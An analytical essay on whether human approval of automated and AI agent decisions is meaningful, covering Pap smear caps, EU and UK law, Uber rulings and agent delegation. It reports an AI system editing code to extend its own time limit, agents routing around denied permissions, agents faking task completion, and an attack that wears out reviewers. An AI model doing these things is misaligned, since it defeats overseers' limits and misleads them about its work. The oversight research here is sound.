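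Users' reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. According to Anthropic, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped Claude because they already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Catching a harmful action is not listed among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. *SWE-chat* found in independent data that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, closer to Anthropic's figure for beginners.

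Interrupting an agent works best against mistakes that unfold slowly, such as a misguided redesign. A command that deletes a folder can finish before the user has read it. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can undo its own mistakes before then, and the user reviews a list of changed files instead of a series of commands. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The system still has to ask before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. The user also still has to approve the final list, and may not read it any more carefully than the prompts.

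## Legal limits on volume and legal duties to review meaningfully

Few laws address nominal approval by limiting how many items a person may review. The United States does this for laboratory workers who screen Pap smears, who may examine at most 100 slides a day. No such limit applies to a programmer approving permission prompts from her AI agent. European and British data protection laws set no number and instead apply a test of whether a person had a real influence on the decision.

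### One hundred slides a day

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. A trained screener, or cytotechnologist, looks at it under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or may become so. Most samples are normal, and a screener can usually report those without a doctor seeing them, so the screener's negative report is a kind of approval. If it is wrong, the error may go unnoticed until the woman's next test or she falls ill.

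In 1987 the Wall Street Journal published "Lax Laboratories", based on a year-long investigation into laboratories that misread these tests. Television journalists took up the story, and the coverage fuelled a national controversy, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Clinical Laboratory Testing*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that witnesses at congressional hearings the next year described overworked and unqualified staff. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments that autumn.

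California already had a limit of 75 slides a day, but it covered only what a laboratory could ask of a screener. Many laboratories got around it by paying for each slide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, because screeners could still volunteer to read more. The federal limit applies to the screener herself, however her employer pays her. It was 80 slides a day when the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* appeared. The current regulation allows 100, with these conditions:

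- The limit covers any 24-hour period and counts the slides a screener examines at every laboratory where she works.
- Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50.
- A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on her accuracy, and reconsider it at least every six months.
- A qualified colleague must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, including some random ones and some from women at higher risk.

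*Informatics applied to cytology* gives the maximum pace as 12.5 slides an hour, which leaves a screener 4.8 minutes per slide. States can set stricter limits. A draft of New York's standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, limits screeners to 80 Pap slides in a day of at least eight hours.

Rescreening a tenth of the negatives finds few of the missed cases, but it can expose a screener who has stopped looking carefully. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 slides, of which 500 are abnormal, and its screener misses 20% of the abnormal ones. She marks 9,600 slides negative, 100 of them wrongly. A random tenth of the negatives would include about ten of the missed cases, and an equally skilled colleague would find eight of them, so the laboratory would still miss 92. If the screener missed 60%, the same colleague would find about 24, which should prompt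 the supervisor to look into the screener's work. In practice the colleague may find fewer, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and only about 1% of the rechecked slides are abnormal in the first example.

When a new test shows a serious abnormality, laboratories must also recheck the woman's negative slides from the previous five years. Screeners can therefore learn how some of their earlier approvals turned out, which Utah's judges rarely do.

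### Whether the maximum became the target

The federal regulation describes 100 slides as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories from using it as a performance target. Official guidance for inspectors adds that not everyone can accurately examine that many. These warnings suggest regulators feared employers would turn the cap into a quota, but they don't show how many employers did.

Enforcement depends on records the laboratory itself keeps. *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), an inspection report, cited a laboratory that lacked proper procedures for reducing the limit on shorter days and for recording how many slides its staff examined and for how long. Without those records, an inspector can't tell whether anyone exceeded the limit. Even accurate daily totals would not show whether a screener rushed through the last 30 slides.

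Computer imaging has made the slide count harder to interpret. Since 2003, American laboratories have been able to use a system that picks out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener looks at those parts and examines the whole slide only if she sees something suspicious. According to *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, such systems reduce fatigue and increase sensitivity, but they also let screeners handle more cases, so laboratories need new workload limits.

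Under federal counting rules from 2010, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected parts, and as one and a half if she then examines all of it. With a daily limit of 100, she can screen 200 slides if she fully examines none of them, but only about 140 if she fully examines one in five. This gives a laboratory that wants more output a reason to prefer screeners who seldom find anything suspicious.

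Several studies cited in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* found that the 2003 system saved time without reducing accuracy. But in 2010 the pathologist Tarik Elsheikh and his colleagues reported that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using it examined more than 100 slides a day. Both findings could be right, since the system may preserve accuracy at a moderate pace but not at the fastest pace the rules allow. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per screener, well below the legal maximum.

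The latest systems show the screener a gallery of cells that software has selected from the slide. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes them as a response to staff shortages and growing volumes. A limit based on whole slides does not fit this work well, because the time needed to review a gallery depends on how many cells it shows and how often the software leaves out an important one.

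It is hard to say how many cancers the cap has helped to catch, because the 1988 law also led to new rules on qualifications, rescreening and inspection. Even a clear fall in missed cancers would not show how much the cap had contributed.

The cap made hurried screening less profitable. Before it, some laboratories charged as little as $1 for a Pap smear to win orders for more expensive tests. The Los Angeles Times reported that fewer did so afterwards, and that demand for screeners rose sharply, as did their salaries. A similar cap would have forced Cigna or GMAC to hire more people or stop requiring signatures. But it would not have given Cigna's doctors patients' records to review, and it would have done little in Utah's rural Seventh District, where judges reviewed requests quickly despite receiving few.

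A numerical cap also suits slides better than most other work. Pap smears all take roughly the same time to examine, whereas a pull request may change two lines or two thousand. A cap on the number of pull requests would encourage programmers to submit larger ones. Under a cap on lines, a routine change to a thousand file names would count the same as a thousand lines of new security code.

### When a human signature does not count

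Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. Under the GDPR, an organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene.

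Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every result, because human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, summarized the guidelines in 2019. It said reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh and interpret it rather than "routinely" apply it.

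Routine agreement can be a sign of rubber-stamping, but a careful reviewer will also almost always agree with a fraud detector that is almost always right. To tell the difference, regulators need to know what the reviewer examined or what happened when the detector was wrong.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that supply scores to others. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it made no decisions because banks decided whether to lend. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

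SCHUFA's argument would have left applicants with little protection. The agency would have owed them no explanation under Article 22 because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. Under the ruling, a bank employee's signature does not always protect the company that produced the score. But the test concerns the score's influence on the decision, not its accuracy. A bank that carefully checked each application and found the scores reliable would refuse most people with low scores, as would a bank that followed the scores without checking.

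### Designing systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

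The Act sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions per person. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' errors are independent.

The Act as passed applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

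### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let people comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

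The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It does not define "meaningful", though it allows a minister to do so by regulation. It sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an analyst approved every recommendation unread, her decisions would still not count as entirely automated, because she had the opportunity to object.

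For everyone else, the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the most detailed account of meaningful review. The reviewer must take into account the data behind the decision, be able to change the outcome, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and risks. The reviewer must do this for every person, before the decision takes effect. Designing the system beforehand does not count as review, and the organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's involvement.

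The guidance also rejects occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. An organisation may have a reviewer with six hours to review 400 decisions. If she reads 40 of them properly, the other 360 are automated and the legal safeguards apply to them. If she spends 54 seconds on each, the organisation might argue that a person was involved in all 400, although she would catch few mistakes. The guidance sets no minimum time, but she could hardly consider all the relevant data in 54 seconds.

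On 13 November 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The draft guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Courts will have to take that code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

The table compares what the rules require.

| Rule | Time | Authority | Competence | Information |
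|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limit on Pap slides | At least eight hours for 100 slides | Not part of the limit | Personal limit based on accuracy | Not part of the limit |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | No figure | Able to change the decision | Competent to disagree | All relevant data |
| EU AI Act | No figure | Able to override or stop the system | Necessary training and competence | The system's abilities and limits, and how to read its output |
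| British draft guidance | Before the decision takes effect, but no figure | Able to alter the decision | Trained to understand the system's logic and risks | The data and factors behind the decision |

The European and British rules address causes of nominal approval that a cap on volume does not, such as a signer who has no access to the file or no power to refuse. But an employer could formally meet most of these rules' requirements and still give a well-trained, fully authorised reviewer far too much to read.

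### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such duties can do harm. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted decisions made by computers alone, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others required human input to be meaningful. He concluded from the experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they often override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

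Green argues that if oversight fails, a policy requiring it makes matters worse by legitimising the algorithm. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that often mistakes honest claimants for fraudsters. The agency can cite a human reviewer as a safeguard instead of defending the software's error rate, which it would otherwise have to do. The reviewer may also take the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of catching. People harmed by the software are no better off, and the agency has avoided the question of whether to use the software at all.

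Under British law, an organisation that admits to automating a decision must tell the person affected and let her contest it. An organisation that claims meaningful human involvement does not owe her those safeguards, so if the involvement is nominal, she gets neither a real review nor the protections for automated decisions. EPIC, an American privacy group, warned the British regulator of a "simple loophole" in which a person presses a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions. The regulator considers such a decision automated, but someone has to find out what the person pressing the button actually did.

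The experiments on reviewers support Green only in part. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, but participants in Yan's experiment blocked more than half of the unwanted actions. Human oversight can therefore be more than nominal under some conditions. Those conditions included having few items to review and clear information about them. A law that merely requires "meaningful" review does not ensure either.

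Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of the existing duties can reply that a legal requirement to review meaningfully gives people something to enforce. Because nominal review breaks the rule, injured people can demand records of what the reviewer did, and the company has to prove that its reviewers do real work or risk losing in court. This depends on people finding out that a computer was involved and on courts being willing to check whether the person who signed reviewed the decision. EU law helps people find out, because they can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot refuse just by calling that logic a trade secret,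 and must put the claim to a court or regulator.

### Proof that review was nominal

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found nothing to show that the team's involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as the judgment is quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

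Uber lost on this point because it could not document its reviews. The drivers did not have to show that anyone in Kraków had clicked through their files unread. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court noted the lack of examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning, talked with them, and then decided whether to deactivate the account permanently. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information, and when Uber failed to comply, a court imposed €584,000 in penalties that October, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports.

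This supports the reply to Green, although a missing record does not prove that a reviewer was inattentive. The Kraków team may have worked carefully without writing much down. Another company could also keep complete records of worthless reviews, for example by having staff tick a box to confirm that they considered all the evidence, an assurance similar to the one given under oath in GMAC's affidavits.

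When the British regulator, the ICO, examined automated hiring tools, most employers told it that their software merely supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that it often saw evidence that managers facing many applications were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It describes a manager who studies the candidates marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Her training requires her to review every score, and she can open every answer, but the ICO still considers the red rejections solely automated.

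The same manager can thus give one candidate a real review and the next a nominal one. This is an understandable use of limited time if the scores are good, since the best candidates will mostly be marked green. But candidates wrongly marked red most need a human review and are the least likely to get one. The regulator's finding is about the procedure, as it did not measure how many good candidates employers lost this way. It told employers to review every candidate meaningfully or apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

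Companies' own descriptions of their oversight therefore deserve some scepticism. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% said they had no oversight. The employers in the hiring study would probably have given similar answers.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case is a poor guide to how regulators will treat nominal review, because the authority found no human involvement to assess. A statement from the French regulator, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber disputed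 this for permanent deactivations, saying its policies included human reviews. Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the appeal court accepts that people took part in some of the decisions, it will have to consider whether they did more than the team in Kraków.

It is possible to gather better evidence of meaningful review than either side produced in Amsterdam. Time stamps can reveal reviews too short to be real, as they did in Utah. A company could also record which files its reviewers opened and why they overruled the software. The strongest proof would come from planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers rejected. The British draft guidance calls for a record of how a person was involved, but not for a test of whether that person would notice a mistake.

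## Whether narrow tasks keep humans in control when each approval is nominal

An organisation that can't get its reviewers to read every item can still limit the damage an unread one can do. Narrow delegation does this by giving an AI agent a bounded task and limited permissions. If an agent can open only one folder and spend no more than $500, approving its work unread seems much less risky. Whether people remain in control depends on what they need to control. A person in charge of an agent may decide:

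- which tasks it gets
- what it may do during each task, such as which files it may open and how much it may spend
- whether to accept each result
- whether to stop the whole system, including tasks that have not started yet

A manager who accepts every result unread directly gives up only the decision about results. She can still choose different tasks, cut the agent's budget or shut it down. But she may not know when she should, because reading results is one of the main ways to find out that a task was a bad idea or that a limit on the agent is too loose. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand a system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

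### Limits that work without attention

The case for narrow delegation is that software can enforce a limit whether or not anyone is watching. An agent with no network access can't send a password to a stranger, even if its user approved the command without reading it. A spending limit applies as strictly to the thousandth purchase as to the first. Someone has to choose the limit carefully, but they can do that once, with time to think, and without having to foresee every possible mistake.

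A company with reliable limits can also calculate its largest possible loss in advance, which it can't do if it relies on reviewers and has never measured how many faults they catch.

Limits can overlap so that one still holds if another fails. Amazon uses three layers, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and a further policy narrows those permissions for the current task. According to the article, none of this is foolproof. Anthropic argues that file access and network access must both be restricted, because a hijacked agent could use whichever was left open to get around the restriction on the other.

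### A thousand tasks with a $500 limit

Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day, and no task can cost it more than $500. Half a percent of the tasks go wrong, each losing the full $500, and a hurried reviewer catches 10% of the faulty ones. On average, five tasks go wrong each day and the reviewer misses 4.5 of them, so the expected daily loss is $2,250. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier model of a reviewer with six hours.

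Without review, the expected loss would be $2,500 a day, so her approvals save the company only $250 a day. If reading each task for five minutes raised the detection rate to 80%, the company would save another $1,750 a day, but the reading would take 83 hours, so each hour would save about $21. A company that trusts its $500 limit might reasonably decide to accept the losses instead.

This calculation treats faults as unrelated. But agents that use the same model and instructions can all make the same mistake, such as reading a European date as an American one on 50 invoices. Repetition helps the reviewer if each appearance gives her an independent chance to catch the mistake. She catches a one-off fault only 10% of the time, but the probability that she would miss the same fault in all 50 tasks is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

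However, catching the fault once prevents most of the loss only if she then stops the remaining tasks. If she does, about nine faulty ones get through first on average, costing about $4,500. If she rejects only that invoice and carries on reviewing, she will reject about five of the 50, and the other 45 will cost $22,500. She might carry on because she doesn't realise the fault is repeated, or because she has no authority to stop the other tasks. If the agents work in parallel, all 50 tasks may have finished before she looks at the first.

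The reviewer's chances to catch a fault also may not be independent. If she catches 10% of faults, she might have a one-in-ten chance of noticing any fault each time she sees it. Or she might always notice certain kinds of fault, which make up 10% of the total, and never notice the rest, in which case 50 chances are no better than one. The table shows the results for both cases and for one in between.

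| How the reviewer misses faults | One-off fault caught | Fault in 50 tasks missed every time | Expected loss if her first catch stops the rest | Expected loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has a 10% chance with every fault | 10% | 0.5% | $4,500 | $22,500 |
| She has a 20% chance with half the kinds of fault and none with the others | 10% | 50% | $13,500 | $22,500 |
| She always catches one kind in ten and never the others | 10% | 90% | $22,500 | $22,500 |

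These reviewers would all score 10% on a test that used each fault only once, so the company would have to give each reviewer the same fault several times to tell them apart.

The evidence is mixed on which reviewer is more realistic. Laboratory research suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, which favours the first row. But a reviewer will miss a fault every time if the screen doesn't show it or she doesn't know it is a fault. Many reviewers may also rely on the same shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers who do this will all miss any fault that the tests don't catch.

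Adding an automated check may not remove reviewers' blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers blocked about 15% of the commands the automated check also blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Some dangerous commands were apparently hard for both the testers and the check to recognise.

A limit on total losses works even if nobody notices the fault. If the company stopped all tasks once the day's losses reached $5,000, the repeated fault would cost it about that much instead of $22,500. With 4.5 undetected faults on an average day, chance alone would trigger the stop about once every two months. But the limit works only for losses that appear in the accounts straight away, so it would not stop losses from a badly worded contract or a leaked password. Somebody also has to restart the system, and if she does so every time without investigating, the limit only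 spreads the loss over several days.

### Small tasks that add up

Money is easy to add up, but other damage can build up without reaching any limit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) asked 19 AI models to edit real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each editing task was followed by a second one that undid it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merge them back into one file in date order. A flawless model would end up with the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the final document with the original.

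After the first pair of edits, the three best models had damaged only 3% to 6% of the content on average. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, the damage was about 25%. The errors were few but severe, and the models gave no sign that anything was wrong. Each edit was a narrow task, and restricting the model to changing only that document would not have prevented any of the damage. A reviewer who checked the document only after the first pair of edits would have had little warning of the later damage.

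The result depends heavily on the kind of document. For Python programs, the average loss was under 1%, according to Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification by the same researchers. They describe the experiment as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and say commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying their own work. Giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code slightly increased the damage. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many of the errors a person would have caught. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do less damage with each edit.

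Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes to a public file and then uploads its changes. A reviewer who sees one step at a time may have good reason to approve all three. With several agents, a different person may approve each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents belonging to different companies can produce failures that no single company's controls can address.

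The American trading firm Knight Capital suffered an extreme case of accumulation in 2012, although its software was not an AI agent. The firm had incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to the stock market, and the system could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 small orders from retail customers, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US financial regulator. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

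The loss averaged about $115 per order sent, so a $500 limit on the loss from each order would probably have done little to stop it. A limit on the total would have helped. Knight had one for the account involved, but *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the account was not linked to any control that would automatically block further orders. Knight relied on its staff to monitor financial exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent a group of employees 97 emails that identified an error. The limit therefore failed in the same way as a nominal approval, because it worked only if somebody paid attention.

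### Permissions that grow and limits that agents get around

Somebody has to approve the limits on each task too, and she may do it as carelessly as she approves results. Checking the permissions for 1,000 separate tasks is as tedious as checking 1,000 results. A company can avoid this by using one set of permissions for every task, but then a mistake in that set affects them all.

Users also have a reason to loosen limits that get in their way, as many Claude Code users did when they wrote rules to skip its prompts. Huawei's cloud business has warned users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, not to grant permissions with a single click to save time. The Next Web reports that Amazon employees want powerful agents with broad access, while security staff want narrow permissions. An employee notices at once when an agent lacks permission to finish a task, but may never notice when it has more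 permission than it needs, so complaints will mostly push toward broader permissions.

In the example with 1,000 tasks, suppose the company raises the limit from $500 to $5,000 because a few tasks kept reaching it. If faulty tasks still lose the full amount, the expected loss rises from $2,250 to $22,500 a day, even though the number of tasks and the quality of review stay the same.

An agent may also find a way around a limit. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president in Amazon's security division, described agents that fixate on one destructive way of doing a task. For example, an agent told to upgrade a database may try to delete it and create it again. If the agent lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to achieve the same result. Brandwine said that Amazon got much better results by telling the agent that the action was wrong because it would disrupt a working service.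 But unlike the limits that make narrow delegation attractive, an explanation works only if the agent follows it.

Passi and Singh describe another example from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system that ran scientific experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It could try this because it had access to the code that was supposed to constrain it. For the same reason, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends putting shutdown switches on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with.

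Even an agent that stays within every limit can do its job badly. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents seemed to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or relied on a flawed reference. None of these errors required a forbidden action. A spending limit would not prevent a wrong scientific result, and the harm might not become clear until other researchers had built on that result.

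Narrow delegation thus gives people fairly good control over the worst a single task can do, as long as the agent can't change the limit and its users don't keep raising it. It gives them much less control over the combined effect of thousands of tasks. To control that effect, somebody has to review it as a whole, or at least set a limit on it.

### Where to spend limited attention

A reviewer who can't read everything might do better to read the tasks that could do the most harm. Suppose 40 of the company's 1,000 daily tasks can lose $10,000 each, while the rest can still lose only $500 each. If half a percent of each kind go wrong, the expected loss before review is $4,400 a day, and the 40 large tasks account for $2,000 of it.

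The reviewer has six hours, and her chance of finding a fault grows with reading time as in the earlier model. If she divides her time equally, she spends about 22 seconds on each task, catches 7% of the faults and saves about $310 a day. If she spends nine minutes on each of the 40 large tasks and ignores the others, she catches 83% of the faults in them and saves about $1,670 a day.

This works only because the stakes are unequal and she knows in advance which tasks are large. If every task could lose $500, she would save about $170 by spreading her time evenly and about $80 by reading only 40 of them. Even with unequal stakes, the gain may be smaller in practice, because the 40 large tasks would contain a fault only about once every five days, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

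Fatigue is another reason to send the reviewer fewer items. Turan simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. An AI model and fixed rules gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review. The reviewer caught every dangerous action it was sent until it reached capacity. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions should be reviewed to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

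| Reviews before the reviewer starts to tire | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she gets them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer 64% to 72% of the actions was therefore safer than sending her all of them, because reviewing more tired her and she then approved dangerous actions that she would have caught earlier. When she was sent less than 64%, additional dangerous actions skipped review.

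Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that more review can be less safe, but not how often it is. The best shares of actions to send for review would probably be quite different in everyday work, because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. If only one action in a hundred were dangerous, and the risk scores were any good, it would probably be best to send reviewers far fewer actions.

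The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If real users are like those testers, they would still miss most dangerous commands with fewer prompts. Yan's participants, who saw prompts in plain language, did much better, so making prompts easier to understand may help many users more than showing fewer of them.

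Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When 88% of the harmless actions went to the reviewer, the malicious one succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When only 26% went to her, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded around 80% of the time under either policy. Selective review means the attacker needs more harmless actions, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

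Someone still has to decide which actions are risky enough to send for review. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing different kinds of reviewer. It labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer, but only 45 as the "cautious" one. Real reviewers may well disagree too, and whoever sets the threshold settles such disagreements for every later action. Setting the threshold is a decision about permissions, so it deserves more care than any single approval.

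### Restoring human judgment or replacing it

Some proposals for overseeing agents would restore human judgment by giving a person a real chance to notice a bad item. Others would replace it with software or a fixed rule. Either can be sensible, but an organisation that replaces human judgment should not keep treating the approvals as evidence that a person checked the work.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the needs of the people who oversee them. They argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills needed for oversight, because people who mostly approve work get less practice doing it. If they are right, nominal approval also threatens the other kinds of control in the long run, since choosing sensible tasks and limits takes the same skills. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, so it is unclear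 how quickly people who work with agents lose these skills.

Several of their remedies would restore judgment. A reviewer might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change her mind. Staff would regularly do the underlying work without AI. Reviewers would not benefit from approving a result, and they would get breaks and changes of task. But extra steps take too much time to use everywhere. Adding one minute to each of 1,000 daily tasks would take nearly 17 hours. The researchers admit that users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

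Other remedies on their list replace human judgment with automated checks, which can test properties that don't require a person's opinion, or with rules that let an agent take some actions without asking. The researchers see these as ways to save reviewers' attention for decisions that need it. It is uncertain whether reviewers give the saved attention to those decisions, just as it is when hospitals remove useless drug alerts.

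Reviewing related changes in a batch could make approval more careful or more nominal. Someone who sees 50 invoices side by side may notice a wrong date repeated on all of them, which she might miss if she saw them one at a time. She could also approve all 50 with one click, much as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals in batches. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors and tracking review times to check whether reviewers are still exercising judgment. A missed error could prompt a break or retraining. They warn that employers could use the data for surveillance. A reviewer whose employer judges her by her reading time could also leave the page open without reading it. Their position paper doesn't test how well any of these remedies work with agents.

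The international experts who met in Singapore in 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is. People might review a plan before the agent starts, change an action it proposes or redirect the agent partway through. Microsoft similarly argued in a response to a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

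Reviewing plans, which users reject far more often than individual commands, lets people once again judge which tasks are worth doing and how to do them. But reviewers learn less from a plan than from commands about what the agent will actually do. Passi and Singh note that an agent can make mistakes both in turning a goal into a plan and in carrying the plan out. According to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers nevertheless tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. In the document experiment, someone could have carefully considered and approved every editing instruction and still ended up with a corrupted ledger.

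Reviewing only high-impact actions restores human judgment about those actions but leaves all the others without human review. This is reasonable if the important actions are easy to recognise, such as payments above a certain amount or the deletion of a live database. It offers little protection when the harm comes from thousands of minor actions, as at Knight Capital, where no single order would have looked important enough to send to a manager.

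Brandwine said that people asked to approve an agent's actions again and again do a good job at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. His view is based on experience in security, and the article gives no measurements to support it. Detection did fall with repetition in Anthropic's experiment, but repetition explained few of the misses.

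Amazon makes the person who deploys an agent responsible for whatever it does, instead of having people approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on that person's behalf. Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end". The policy tries to encourage more judgment beforehand, when the employee decides what the agent should do and what access it needs, in place of judgment about individual actions. That is fairer than blaming a reviewer who had seconds to look at each prompt, because the employee had some say over the agent's permissions. But if the agent finds a destructive way to do its task that nobody foresaw, the employee could still become one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

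Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon lost orders and revenue after an incident involving advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company then added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance. These reviews restore human judgment if the engineers get few enough changes to read them properly. If developers keep producing more code with AI, the senior engineers may eventually be overloaded too.

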